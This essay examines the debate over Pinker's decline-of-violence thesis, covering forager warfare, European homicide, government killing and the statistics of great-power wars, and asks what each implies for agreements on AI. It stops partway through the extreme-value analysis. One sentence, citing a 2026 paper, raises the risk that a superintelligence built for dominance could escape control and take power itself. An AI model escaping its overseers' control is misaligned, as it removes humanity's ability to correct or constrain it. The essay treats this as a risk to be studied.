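# What the debate over the long-run decline of violence implies for coordinating on AI

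## What is claimed about the decline of violence, and why would it matter for AI?

The decline-of-violence thesis holds that people are now less likely to be killed or hurt by other people than they were in earlier centuries, whether in war, in private quarrels or by their own cruel rulers. Its best-known defender is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book started a still unresolved debate among statisticians, anthropologists, historians and political scientists. Part of the debate concerns the great powers, the few militarily strongest states of their time, which have fought no world war since 1945.

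That part matters for AI because rival states and companies are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. No government above the states could make them build it safely. If rivals have learned to keep the peace without such a government, they might also be able to govern AI by agreement. The precedent is much weaker if fear or luck kept the peace.

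### Pinker's thesis

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) argues that violence has declined over long stretches of time, from war to the spanking of children, and that the present may be the most peaceful era in our species' history. In his lecture *A History of Violence* (2011), he divides this change into six declines and gives the immediate causes of each.

The "Pacification Process" began about five thousand years ago, when states spread over peoples who had lived without them. Pinker reports that violence caused a little over 15 percent of deaths on average across 20 archaeological samples of such peoples. He puts the figure at about 3 percent for the whole world in the 20th century, including genocides and man-made famines. He argues that early rulers opposed feuds among their subjects because they lost taxpayers to them, not out of kindness. The "Civilizing Process",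 a name Pinker took from the sociologist Norbert Elias, ran from the Middle Ages to the present and cut an English person's risk of being murdered about fiftyfold. Kings replaced feuding lords with national courts, while money and better transport gave people more to gain from trade than from plunder. The "Humanitarian Revolution" came next, mostly in the 18th century, when European states gave up judicial torture and began to restrict the death penalty (English law had 222 capital offences in that century and four by 1861). Pinker points to printing and literacy to explain this change. He thinks rising wealth explains it poorly, because English incomes hardly grew before the 19th century.

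The fourth decline matters most for AI. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of direct, large-scale war between great powers since 1945 the "Long Peace". Pinker counts no wars in that period between the United States and the Soviet Union, or between the countries of Western Europe, which had earlier started about two new wars a year for six centuries. He considers the Korean War, where fighting ended in 1953, the last war between great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other there, so the Long Peace starts in 1945 only if China is not counted as a great power in 1950. The two remaining declines are a "New Peace" since the end of the Cold War, with fewer civil wars and genocides, and the "Rights Revolutions" against violence towards minorities, women, children, gay people and animals.

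Pinker attributes all six to changed circumstances rather than a change in human nature. People still have both motives for violence and faculties that restrain it, and circumstances determine which prevail. His first cause is the Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that holds a monopoly on legitimate force. It reduces violence in three ways. The threat of punishment makes attacking less attractive. People don't need a reputation for revenge, because the state deters their enemies. And courts judge disputes in place of the parties, who each exaggerate the other's malice. Pinker adds that violence tends to return where the state's reach ends, as in failed states and among drug gangs, who cannot take their disputes to court. His next cause is commerce, which makes people more valuable to their trading partners alive than dead. In 2011 he doubted that the United States and China would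 fight, because China made goods for the United States and held its debt. The remaining causes are changes in norms and reasoning. Reading and travel accustom people to other points of view, and education leads them to treat violence as a problem to solve.

The Leviathan cannot explain the Long Peace among the great powers because no world state exists, so Pinker turns to Immanuel Kant, who proposed in 1795 that democracy, trade and an international community promote peace. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found in regression analyses that each of the three predicts peace when the others are held constant. Pinker considers nuclear weapons an unlikely cause. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he reasons that the Second World War had already shown how ruinous a conventional war would be. This argument still relies on fear, but of conventional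 war rather than nuclear weapons.

Pinker warns in the book's preface that the decline is "not guaranteed to continue", and in later answers to critics he insists that he is describing the past and that violence might well rise again. He tentatively predicts that wars between developed states will not return soon, but he calls wars involving non-democracies too capricious to predict. Those would include a war between the United States and China, whose rivalry is at the centre of most writing about an AI race.

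Critics dispute different parts of this. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson disputes the first decline and considers Pinker's prehistoric cases unrepresentative. Statistical critics such as Aaron Clauset, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dispute the fourth, arguing that the record of wars is too short to rule out chance. Historians answered the book with *The Darker Angels of Our Nature: Refuting the Pinker Theory of History and Violence* (2021). Others accept most of the trends. In *Pinker the Prophet*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist Robert Jervis agreed that wars have become less frequent over the centuries, though unsteadily, but found the record on civil wars less clear.

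### Measures and terms

Some of the disagreement comes from what people count. A war's severity is its battle deaths in total, its intensity is those deaths as a share of the combatants' populations, and its prevalence is the same deaths as a share of world population. Figures that Stephen Clare gives in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* show how far these come apart. By severity the worst war since 1816 is the Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths. By intensity it is the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which killed 30 soldiers for every 1,000 citizens of the countries involved. The Second World War's prevalence was about 0.7 percent, on a world population of some 2.3 billion. (The more familiar figure of 3 percent includes civilians; on a comparable count, Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5 percent.)

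Whether war has declined can depend on whether wars are measured by their raw size or relative to world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined wars from 1816 to 2007 and found no decline in raw size, but a likely decline from 1947 onwards after dividing by world population. Pinker defends the division, arguing that anyone who goes by totals must prefer halving the population at an unchanged murder rate to cutting the murder rate by a third. This is a fair point about how dangerous it is to be alive in a given century, but scaling also magnifies errors in the data. A largely admiring review of Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, written for mental health professionals and published under the same title, notes that eight million deaths in the fall of Rome become 105 million after his adjustment. It also reports that the estimate for the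 atrocity Pinker ranks as the worst, an eighth-century Chinese revolt, came from a blogger who later cut the figure by more than 60 percent.

War deaths also follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up much of the total. In the dataset that 80,000 Hours uses, which covers 95 interstate wars, the median number of battle deaths per war is 8,000 and the mean is 334,000. An average taken from a short, quiet stretch can therefore be far too low.

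Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing such weapons for decades, and no court or police force could stop it. Under anarchy, much depends on rivals' cooperative capacity, which is their ability to reach agreements, check compliance and keep to the agreements under strain. China and the United States fell short of this in 2022, when China walked out of their climate talks to protest American conduct over Taiwan.

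Rules can still rely on force. In an enforced agreement, the parties themselves check compliance and punish breaches. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, and the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that a Russian missile broke the terms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from international security agreements. Coercive control, by contrast, means governing AI through an actor that can force compliance on states or developers that have not consented. American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, are a mild and partial example. The extreme case would be a state that reached superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) first and used it to dominate everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of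 an AI Race*, observe that such a state could turn anarchy into hierarchy, but that the AI might escape control and take the top place itself.

### From war to AI in three steps

Few works connect the two debates. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, starts from the Long Peace described by Gaddis and Pinker and warns that war between great powers would make unsafe technology more likely. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, asks whether the peace has structural causes or was luck, and treats competition over AI as one thing that could end it. Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty to keep states from fighting over superintelligence or with it. To argue that states would sign and keep the treaty, they rely on research into why Britain and the United States ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and they make hardly any use of the long-run record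 of violence.

Elsewhere, the AI literature tends to treat peace as a condition for agreement, not as evidence about whether agreement works. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) is typical in holding that a flourishing future probably needs far more global cooperation than exists today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cooperation between countries and AI laboratories may need a favourable political climate, and that strategies relying on such cooperation should go ahead "while peace lasts". Neither claim explains why the peace has lasted. An argument from the history of violence to AI has to be pieced together from both debates, and it takes three steps.

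A fall in murders within England doesn't mean that relations between England and France became more peaceful, unless the same cause affected both. For AI, the relevant record is of relations between great powers, which is by far the shortest and most disputed part of Pinker's evidence that violence has declined.

**What caused the decline?** Pinker concedes that peaceful societies also tend to be richer, better governed and more open to trade, and that it is hard to tell which of these came first. A reviewer in Commonweal objected that the declines are millennia apart, have quite different causes and may not be part of a single trend. If so, good evidence that states suppressed feuding would do little to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

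**Does that cause operate between rivals building AI?** A real cause of the decline may still be absent between AI rivals. The Leviathan applies to two AI companies in one country, because their government can fine them or shut them down, but it does not apply to two governments. Trade connects the United States and China, but export controls have reduced it in AI. AI could also change the causes. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help monitor arms control and let states make binding promises. They also note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts missiles, and that fear of a rival pulling ahead has been a recognised cause of war since Thucydides. Such fear contributes to a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. 80,000 Hours finds one already between the United States and China, since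 terms that look fair today may look lopsided after another decade of faster Chinese growth.

The hopeful argument is that people have learned to settle disputes without killing, that even great powers have done so for eighty years, and that they can therefore agree on limits to AI. This conclusion depends on the risk of war having really fallen, and on it having fallen because states learned to cooperate rather than because fear of destruction made them cautious. It also depends on the habit of cooperation extending to AI, and governments that have stopped invading one another may still be willing to train a dangerous model in secret.

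In the doubtful version, the peace came from force or luck, so an agreement without enforcement will fail. This inference sounds more cautious but depends on the same three steps as the other version, and force and luck are incompatible answers to the first step. If the peace was luck, the underlying risk of war never fell. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of eighty years without a great-power war at roughly one in five, assuming the rate of the past five centuries, about two such wars per century. Luck would remove a reason for trusting agreements without showing that they fail. If force made the peace, the risk did fall, and the implications for AI depend on whether rivals can threaten each other effectively over it. If they can, the threat may be what makes an enforced agreement hold. A peace built on deterrence would not be an argument for coercive control either, because neither superpower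 could impose its terms on the other during the Cold War.

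## Did people kill each other less once they lived under states?

The claim that force makes peace is easiest to test inside countries, where an authority can punish people who attack each other. Pinker supports it mainly with the first two of his six declines, the fall in violent deaths among stateless peoples and the fall in European murders. The size of the first fall depends on how violent life was before states existed, and the highest estimates of that are several times the lowest.

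### Foragers and war

Pinker took much of his evidence from the economist Samuel Bowles, who had collected it to answer a different question. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) asked whether war among early humans was deadly enough to help altruism evolve. People who risk death for their group tend to leave fewer descendants than those who don't, so altruism should die out. It could still spread if groups with many altruists kept beating groups with few. To judge whether this was plausible, Bowles needed the share of all deaths that came from fighting between groups. He defined war broadly, as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to harm members of another, so his figure includes ambushes and revenge killings.

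Bowles found 34 sources and judged 14 of them unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, but he kept three of those after re-estimating their figures. That left 15 archaeological sources, which report on skeletons, and eight ethnographic ones, which describe peoples whom anthropologists could observe or interview. War accounted for 14 percent of deaths on average in both groups. At the archaeological sites, the share ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a cemetery in Nubia. Bowles warned that archaeologists may be more likely to publish on skeletons that show signs of violence. He also noted that his figure might be too low, because when US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone, and the rest would have left no mark on a skeleton.

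Some of the deaths were not caused by war among foragers. Mogensen (2021), in *Is War Declining?*, describes an objection by the anthropologist Douglas Fry. The Ache of Paraguay have the highest rate of the eight ethnographic cases, 30 percent, but the original study attributes all 46 of the deaths that Bowles counted to shootings by Paraguayans. The killers of the Hiwi in the sample were Venezuelans, including ranchers who wanted Hiwi land. Fry also excludes the Ayoreo, who grew crops, and the Modoc, who were partly settled and had a hierarchy, because he thinks early humans were mobile and egalitarian. He gets an ethnographic mean of 7 percent. The numbers in Bowles's table give 10 percent if all four peoples are left out, and 7 only if the Ache and Hiwi stay in with no war deaths. Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that without the Ache and Hiwi, the ethnographic mean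 is still 11 percent and the mean of the whole sample is 13 percent.

The archaeological cases have a different weakness. Pinker combined Bowles's cases with an older list by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, for a total of 21. In *Pinker's List*, Ferguson (2013) reviewed each case and argued that seven do not belong there. One site has no violent deaths. At another, the only evidence of war is a single victim, who could have died in many ways. Calumnata in Algeria has two supposed victims among 60 skeletons, and the first study of the bones concluded that one had probably collided with something like a jagged rock. Ferguson accepts that the remaining cases show real violence but considers them a selection of unusually deadly places. His own survey of Europe and the Near East found war rare in the earliest remains and common only later.

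Ferguson also thought the estimated death toll at Jebel Sahaba, the Nubian cemetery, was too high, because many of the supposed arrowheads are unworked chips of stone. But when Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the bones in 2021, they found wounds on 41 of 61 people. Some of the wounds had healed and others had not, which suggests repeated raids.

*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg 2013) used a standard sample of the world's cultures to avoid picking cases by hand. Fry and Söderberg kept the 21 societies that other researchers' ratings identified as mobile forager bands, searched the main early ethnographies of each for every killing, and found 148. Ten of the societies had no killings by more than one attacker, and three had no killings at all. Where the numbers of killers and victims were clear, 55 percent of the events were one person killing one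 other, and common motives included a dispute over a woman, an insult or an earlier murder. About a third of the killings arose from disputes between groups, and three quarters of those took place among a single people, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war.

Bowles objected that this does not measure what he had measured. A people can have more murders than war deaths and still lose many of its members to war, and a count of killings without population figures doesn't show what share died that way. He also pointed out that all 21 societies were at least formally under a state when ethnographers described them, and that those states had used soldiers and money to stop private fighting. Among the Inupiaq of Alaska, Bowles wrote, violence between groups was extraordinarily frequent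 before the state took control, whereas the northern North American peoples in Fry and Söderberg's sample show almost none.

In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki (2024) found a more basic problem with the count. Fry and Söderberg recorded war deaths only where the ethnographer gave a definite number, so a people whose ethnographer described its wars in general terms scored zero. Their source on the Yukaghir of Siberia describes villages that kept watch against raids, and attackers who killed a watchman and the sleeping warriors. Their source on the Paiute mentions armour and scalps. Yet both peoples appear in the study as if they had no war. Glowacki thinks most known foragers fought at least occasionally, and that they also traded and made peace with their neighbours. Fry returned to the subject in 2025, and Glowacki (2025) disputed him again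 in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*.

So 14 percent is probably too high for mobile foragers, and "no war" is wrong for many of them. If Bowles is right that states had already pacified the peaceful foragers, their peacefulness is what Pinker's Leviathan thesis predicts, but they can't show what life was like before states. Only peoples observed both before and after they came under a state can show that, and there are few good records of such peoples. Contact with states could also make life more dangerous, as it did for the Ache and Hiwi.

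### State or size?

Pinker answers that the dispute over foragers does not bear directly on his argument, because he compares all people without a state to people who live under one. But states have far more inhabitants than stateless societies, and population size alone might explain the difference in death rates.

According to *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017), the anthropologist Dean Falk and her colleague Charles Hildebolt compared population size with deaths from conflicts between groups in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 stateless human societies, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second. Larger populations had a smaller share of their members killed each year. The same was true among the chimpanzees, which have no government. Mogensen notes that the trend also holds among the stateless societies alone.

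Part of the reason is arithmetic. A raid that kills five people kills 5 percent of a band of 100, but killing the same share of a country of 40 million would take two million deaths. Armies also tend to grow more slowly than the populations that supply them. If each tenfold increase in population brings only five times as many war deaths, the death rate halves each time. A society of ten million would then have a sixteenth of the death rate of a society of a thousand, even if its people were no more peaceful. In general, if deaths grow in proportion to P^b, where P is the population and b is less than 1, the death rate is proportional to P^(b−1) and falls as P rises.

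Rahul Oka and colleagues worked out how population, the size of war parties and casualties are related. They report in their abstract, quoted in New Savanna (2018), that after allowing for scale they found no difference between small-scale and state societies in how much the societies invested in conflict or how lethal it was.

This makes Pinker's comparison much weaker, since we would expect a large state to have a low rate of war deaths even if the state did nothing to reduce them. But it doesn't refute the Leviathan theory. Falk and Hildebolt counted deaths in fights between groups, while a monopoly on force is supposed to reduce killing within a group. That monopoly may also be why the group is so large, because it brings villages that could otherwise raid each other under one government.

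In *The Evolution of War*, the historian Ian Morris (2012) starts from the fact that foragers who lose a fight can usually move away. Farmers can't easily do so, because they have invested in cleared fields and irrigation and neighbours occupy the land around them. Winners therefore absorbed losers into larger societies, whose rulers suppressed fighting among their subjects. Morris thinks this lowered the rate of violent death from 10–20 percent in nonagricultural societies to 1–2 percent in the 20th century. His starting figure relies on Keeley and on later work by Bowles, so the objections to their samples apply to it too. His explanation could still be right even if the fall was smaller.

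### A rise before the fall

Pinker's stateless peoples include both mobile foragers and settled farmers, whose rates of violent death were very different. The sociologist Tibor Rutar separated the two groups in a 2024 article in *Theory and Society*, which he summarises in *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*. Among mobile foragers, violence killed about 122 people per 100,000 each year. In the wider group of stateless societies he uses to represent early farmers, it killed 486 or more. Under states between 1400 and 2000, armed conflicts and genocides killed an average of about 19 per 100,000 each year. Murders added perhaps another 10 to 30, depending on the period.

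Skeletons show a similar pattern. *Violence Before Agriculture*, a 2022 report by John Halstead and Phil Thomson, used a dataset that José María Gómez and colleagues published in 2016. It found signs of violent death on 1.7 percent of pre-agricultural skeletons and 5.2 percent of early farmers' skeletons, or 3.4 and 9.2 percent after correcting for wounds that leave no trace on bone. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson highlighted the low figure that Gómez and colleagues gave for the oldest populations, about 2 percent.

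On these numbers, violence rose three- or fourfold when people settled down and farmed, and states later reduced it by a large amount. That fall was from a peak a few thousand years old, not from a level that had lasted since the beginning of the species. The estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Data review* warns that levels of violence differ widely between stateless societies, and that studies often can't tell whether a killer came from the victim's own group or another. Rutar says he has become less sure of Fry's results since reading Glowacki. His average for states also begins in 1400, almost five thousand years after the first governments arose in what is now southern Iraq and south-western Iran.

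Joerg Baten, Giacomo Benati and Arkadiusz Sołtysiak (2023) cover much of this gap in *Violence trends in the ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*. They collected records of more than 3,500 skeletons from the region and measured how many had head injuries or weapon wounds. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when towns were growing and the first centralised governments were forming. It fell between 3300 and 1500 BCE, under the early Bronze Age states with their courts and written laws. It rose again between 1500 and 400 BCE, a period of drought, collapsing kingdoms and expanding empires such as Assyria.

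The first fall came at about the time the Leviathan thesis predicts. The later rise is harder to explain this way, because states ruled the region throughout and some of them were stronger than any before. We can't tell from a head wound whether the attacker was a neighbour or a foreign soldier, so the rise may reflect war between states more than disorder within them. Gómez and colleagues likewise found that violent death was much more common in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages than in the Palaeolithic. Morris's account may partly explain this. He argues that across much of Eurasia between about 200 and 1400 CE, wars broke up large states about as often as they built them. If he is right, people were protected by states that lasted, and for long periods few did.

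### Murder in Europe

The evidence for the second decline is much better, because medieval coroners and courts kept records of killings. The criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled hundreds of local estimates in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003). In England the yearly homicide rate was about 23 per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries, 7 in the 16th, 5 in the 17th, between 1 and 2 in the 18th and 19th, and below 1 in the first half of the 20th. This is a fall of nearly thirtyfold, compared with the fiftyfold fall that Pinker reports. In the Low Countries the rate fell from about 47 in the late Middle Ages to 25 in the 16th century and below 2 in the 19th. Italy's decline was slower. Its rate rose from about 56 in the 13th and 14th centuries to 73 in the 15th, then fell to 47 in the 16th.

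The early homicide figures are uncertain because historians have to guess how many people lived in a medieval town. Better medicine also lowers the homicide rate by saving some victims who would once have died, but most of the fall came before doctors could do much for a stab wound.

Norbert Elias had offered an explanation in 1939 in *The Civilizing Process*. Pinker's account of kings and trade follows the book, which also describes how people's habits changed. Once kings had taken over the use of force, nobles who had lived by fighting had to win favour at court, where an outburst of temper could ruin them. They restrained themselves out of prudence at first and later out of habit, and parents taught this restraint to their children. Elias traced the change through books of manners, which told readers, for example, how to handle a knife at the table without alarming anyone. Morris recalls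 that many people thought the Second World War had discredited this theory, until later homicide counts supported it.

Elias combined force and manners in one process, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. There are several clues.

Professional police came too late to have started the decline. When London's Metropolitan Police was founded in 1829, England's homicide rate had already fallen by more than 90 percent. Courts and executions were much older, so the threat of punishment could still have mattered, but murder stayed rare after Parliament abolished the death penalty for nearly all crimes over the next few decades. Murder also did not fall first where rulers were strongest. Eisner pointed out that it fell in parts of Europe that never had a powerful central government, while Italian cities with large police forces remained violent. The upper classes also gave up killing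 earlier than the poor did. This fits Elias's account of court life better than a simple theory of deterrence, because nobles were better able than anyone else to escape punishment.

Randolph Roth found in *American Homicide* (2009) that murders among unrelated adults in the United States became more common as people's trust in their government fell, and less common as it rose. They were frequent where many people thought the authorities illegitimate, as in the years around the Civil War. This is only a correlation, and high murder rates could themselves reduce trust. Still, it suggests that states reduce killing partly because people accept their authority.

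In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated from data on 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018 that every 10 to 17 additional officers prevent one homicide a year. This is good evidence that enforcement saves lives today, but the cities already had courts, police and widespread habits of restraint, so it can't show whether enforcement would achieve much without them. The European record suggests that it might not, or at least not for a long time, since the fall in homicide in England took some five centuries.

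### Killing by governments

A state that can disarm its subjects can also kill them, and those deaths aren't included in murder statistics. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel called such killing "democide" and included genocide, political murder, massacres and deaths in labour camps. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times the number of soldiers who died in battle. He later raised his estimate for the century to 262 million, mainly because he had come to see the Chinese famine of 1958–62 as mass murder and had revised his figures for colonial rule. Matthew White, who collects estimates of historical atrocities, estimated that genocide and tyranny killed about 83 million people in the 20th century and man-made famines another 44 million.

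Much of the disagreement is over which deaths to blame on the government. A famine may result from malice, indifference or a policy whose failure officials were too frightened to report. Some of the disagreement is over the facts. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule, using sources from before the Soviet archives opened. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use the archives, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million people, and that the total rises to about nine million with foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps.

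These numbers are large enough to affect the comparison with stateless peoples. White's total for the 20th century, including wars and famines, is 188 million, or about 3 percent of the roughly six billion people who died in the century. That is close to Halstead and Thomson's corrected 3.4 percent for people before agriculture. Rummel's highest figure plus the battle deaths raises the share to about 5 percent. Yearly rates are a fairer comparison, because people in the past died younger and so more of them died each year. With an average world population of about three billion, White's total comes to some 60 deaths per 100,000 a year and the higher total to about 100. Halstead and Thomson's estimates, as Rutar gives them, are 103 for pre-agricultural people and 277 for early farmers. By the higher count, the 20th century was much safer than early farming life but hardly safer than life as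 a forager.

Governments also differed widely in how many people they killed, which the average doesn't show. Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China account for a large part of every estimate, and none of them had courts, elections or a free press that could restrain the rulers. All three firmly controlled the use of force within their territory. That monopoly protects people from their neighbours, but it didn't protect them from the government, and where it was most complete it made organised killing easier. Rummel concluded that the danger of governments killing people grows with their rulers' unchecked power.

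States that kept the peace at home still fought wars abroad, and no one held a monopoly on force over their rulers. In Morris's account, rulers stopped their subjects from fighting each other largely so that they could fight other societies more effectively, and wars between societies grew bloodier as the societies grew.

Morris also addresses how such a monopoly comes about. Hobbes distinguished a commonwealth that people set up by agreement from one that a conqueror imposes. Morris finds that in practice the two are always combined, because large societies need consent to hold together but that consent has always depended on force. He thinks war, or the fear of it, is almost the only thing that has ever created large societies. If he is right, the history of states supports the claim that a common authority can reduce killing among those it governs, but it offers hardly any examples of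 rivals creating one peacefully. That matters for any proposal to place a single authority over the states that are building AI.

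## Could the peace between great powers since 1945 be luck?

If the risk of war between great powers has fallen, something other than a Leviathan reduced it. But the risk could also be the same as in 1900, and the world could have been lucky for eighty years.

The peace could be luck even though wars have causes. In the Popular Science interview *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war is not in decline, compared war and peace to an unreliable drinks machine. The machine is mechanical, but the people pushing the buttons can't see inside it, so to them it looks like chance whether a can comes out. He said that peace in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came down to one person's decision not to use nuclear weapons. The dispute is over whether the odds of war have changed, and several researchers have tried to settle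 it from the record of past wars.

### Richardson's model

Most of them start from the work of the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. He studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and concluded that their timing and their size each follow a simple rule.

The timing of new wars follows a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, whatever happened before. A long peace therefore makes the next war neither more nor less likely. If wars of some kind start at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that none starts in t years is e^(−λt). The economist Michael Spagat points out in *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017) that if a kind of huge war came once every 80 years on average, the world could easily go 150 years without one. The chance of that is e^(−150/80), or about 15 percent.

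The sizes of wars follow a power law. Above some minimum, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant greater than 1. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted this rule to the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003, and found α to be about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability that a war kills more than x people is then proportional to x^(−(α − 1)), or x^(−0.53). A war ten times as deadly is therefore only 3.4 times as rare, and one a hundred times as deadly is about 11 times as rare.

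Few everyday quantities behave like this. Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If you met them in random order, you would see long runs of tiny people and then a giant whose height alone changed the average so far.

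Under Richardson's two rules, decades can pass without a very large war. In Clauset's data, a new war between states began every 1.9 years on average, and each had the same small chance of becoming enormous. Clauset estimates that a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going eighty years without one is about 60 percent.

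The model is stationary, meaning that its probabilities never change. Clauset could not distinguish the actual timing and sizes of wars from what the model would generate, even though the number of states, their weapons and their trade had all changed enormously. He calls this close fit a mystery.

### Two wars a century, or fourteen?

Braumoeller applied the same reasoning to the largest wars. According to *An End to War?*, the Mershon Center's summary of his project at Ohio State University, he counted an average of two "systemic" wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2 percent chance each year. The chance of 70 years without one is then 0.98^70, or about 24 percent. That chance takes about 149 years to fall below 5 percent, the conventional threshold for rejecting luck as an explanation. Braumoeller therefore concluded that the world would need some 150 years without such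 a war before anyone could be confident that the risk had fallen.

Pinker got a very different answer, one in a thousand, for the chance of 65 years with at most one war between great powers. He used the rate of such wars from 1495 to 1945 as his baseline, and allowed one war because of Korea. In a Poisson process with m expected wars, the probability of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). This equals 0.001 when m is about 9.2, or 0.14 wars a year over 65 years, which is seven times Braumoeller's rate.

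Mogensen compared the two calculations and could not see why their results differed so much, since both rely mainly on a list of wars that the political scientist Jack Levy published in 1983. Braumoeller's and Pinker's formulas give almost the same results for rare events, so the choice of formula does not explain the difference.

Pinker's and Braumoeller's rates probably differ because they count different wars. Goldstein reprinted the full list in *Data Analysis 3*. It contains 119 wars that involved a great power, and in 64 of them great powers fought on both sides. All of those 64 except the Korean War began before 1945, and 63 wars in 450 years is 0.14 a year, Pinker's rate. Many were small by later standards. The siege of Boulogne in 1544–46, for example, killed about 8,000 English and French soldiers. Braumoeller, however, told Popular Science that he meant really big wars like the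 two World Wars. He didn't give a cut-off there, but counting only wars among five or more great powers gives nine in 450 years, which is exactly his rate of 2 percent a year. The nine are the Thirty Years' War, Louis XIV's Dutch War, the War of the League of Augsburg, the wars of the Spanish and Austrian successions, the Seven Years' War, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (taken as one) and the two World Wars. This count leaves out the Russian Civil War, in which outside powers intervened.

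Pinker and Braumoeller probably don't disagree about the record. Pinker asked how surprising it is that hardly any two great powers have fought each other, and Braumoeller asked the same about the absence of a general war. The one-in-five chance that 80,000 Hours gives for eighty years of peace assumes two wars a century, so it also applies only to general wars.

Pinker's figure has a weakness of its own, because the rate of wars between great powers was falling long before 1945. On Levy's list, 27 of them began between 1495 and 1599, 17 in the 17th century, ten in the 18th and only five in the 19th. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, so for this kind of war the assumption of a constant rate since 1495 is wrong. Pinker did repeat his calculation with a baseline that starts in 1815, but for all wars that involve a great power, including wars against weak states. The same calculation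 for wars between great powers gives a less striking result:

| Wars counted, from Levy's list | Number | Per year | Chance of a record as peaceful as the 65 years after 1945 | The same for 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between great powers, 1495–1945 | 63 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Between great powers, 1816–1945 | 8 | 0.06 | 9% | 4% |
| Among five or more great powers, 1495–1945 | 9 | 0.02 | 27% | 20% |

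(The first two rows allow one war, for Korea, and the last allows none.)

The middle row is the most useful for judging whether great powers have become less ready to fight each other. Its 80-year figure of 4 percent is close to the conventional threshold for rejecting luck as an explanation, but it is based on only eight wars. Two of these, the intervention in Russia's civil war and a Soviet–Japanese border war in 1939, are doubtful cases. Without them, the figure rises to about 12 percent.

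Wars between great powers became deadlier as they became rarer. Goldstein found that they killed around 10,000 soldiers a year in the 16th century, when hardly a year passed without one. They killed about 100,000 a year at their peaks between 1648 and 1815, and about two million a year in the World Wars. He suggested that an era of even fewer and more severe wars may have begun around 1945. If so, the Long Peace continues a trend several centuries old, and we can infer little from it about how bad the next war would be.

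Starting the count at a date chosen because peace followed it can also mislead. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, recall the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining in Europe. Buckle pointed to almost forty years of peace before the recent fighting and asked how much of the improvement was due to moral feelings. He had the facts right by Levy's list, which shows no war between great powers from 1815 to 1853. It also shows none from 1871 to 1914.

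### Two thousand years of wars

Because the modern record is short, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, went back to Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60–61 CE. They collected 565 conflicts up to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. They split very long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years, because they think Pinker made the Middle Ages look more violent by treating more than a century of Mongol invasions as one event.

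They analysed the death tolls both as historians reported them and after rescaling to today's world population, an adjustment much like Pinker's. Since many old figures are uncertain, they generated 100,000 alternative versions of the data, drawing each death toll at random between the lowest and highest estimates. Their results barely changed.

They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare and extreme events, to fit a curve to the larger conflicts. Under this curve, the chance that a conflict above some threshold u kills more than z people is

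(1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ measures how fat the tail is. When ξ is greater than 1, the average has no finite value, because ever larger wars keep pushing it up. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at about 1.5 for the reported deaths and 1.6 for the rescaled ones.

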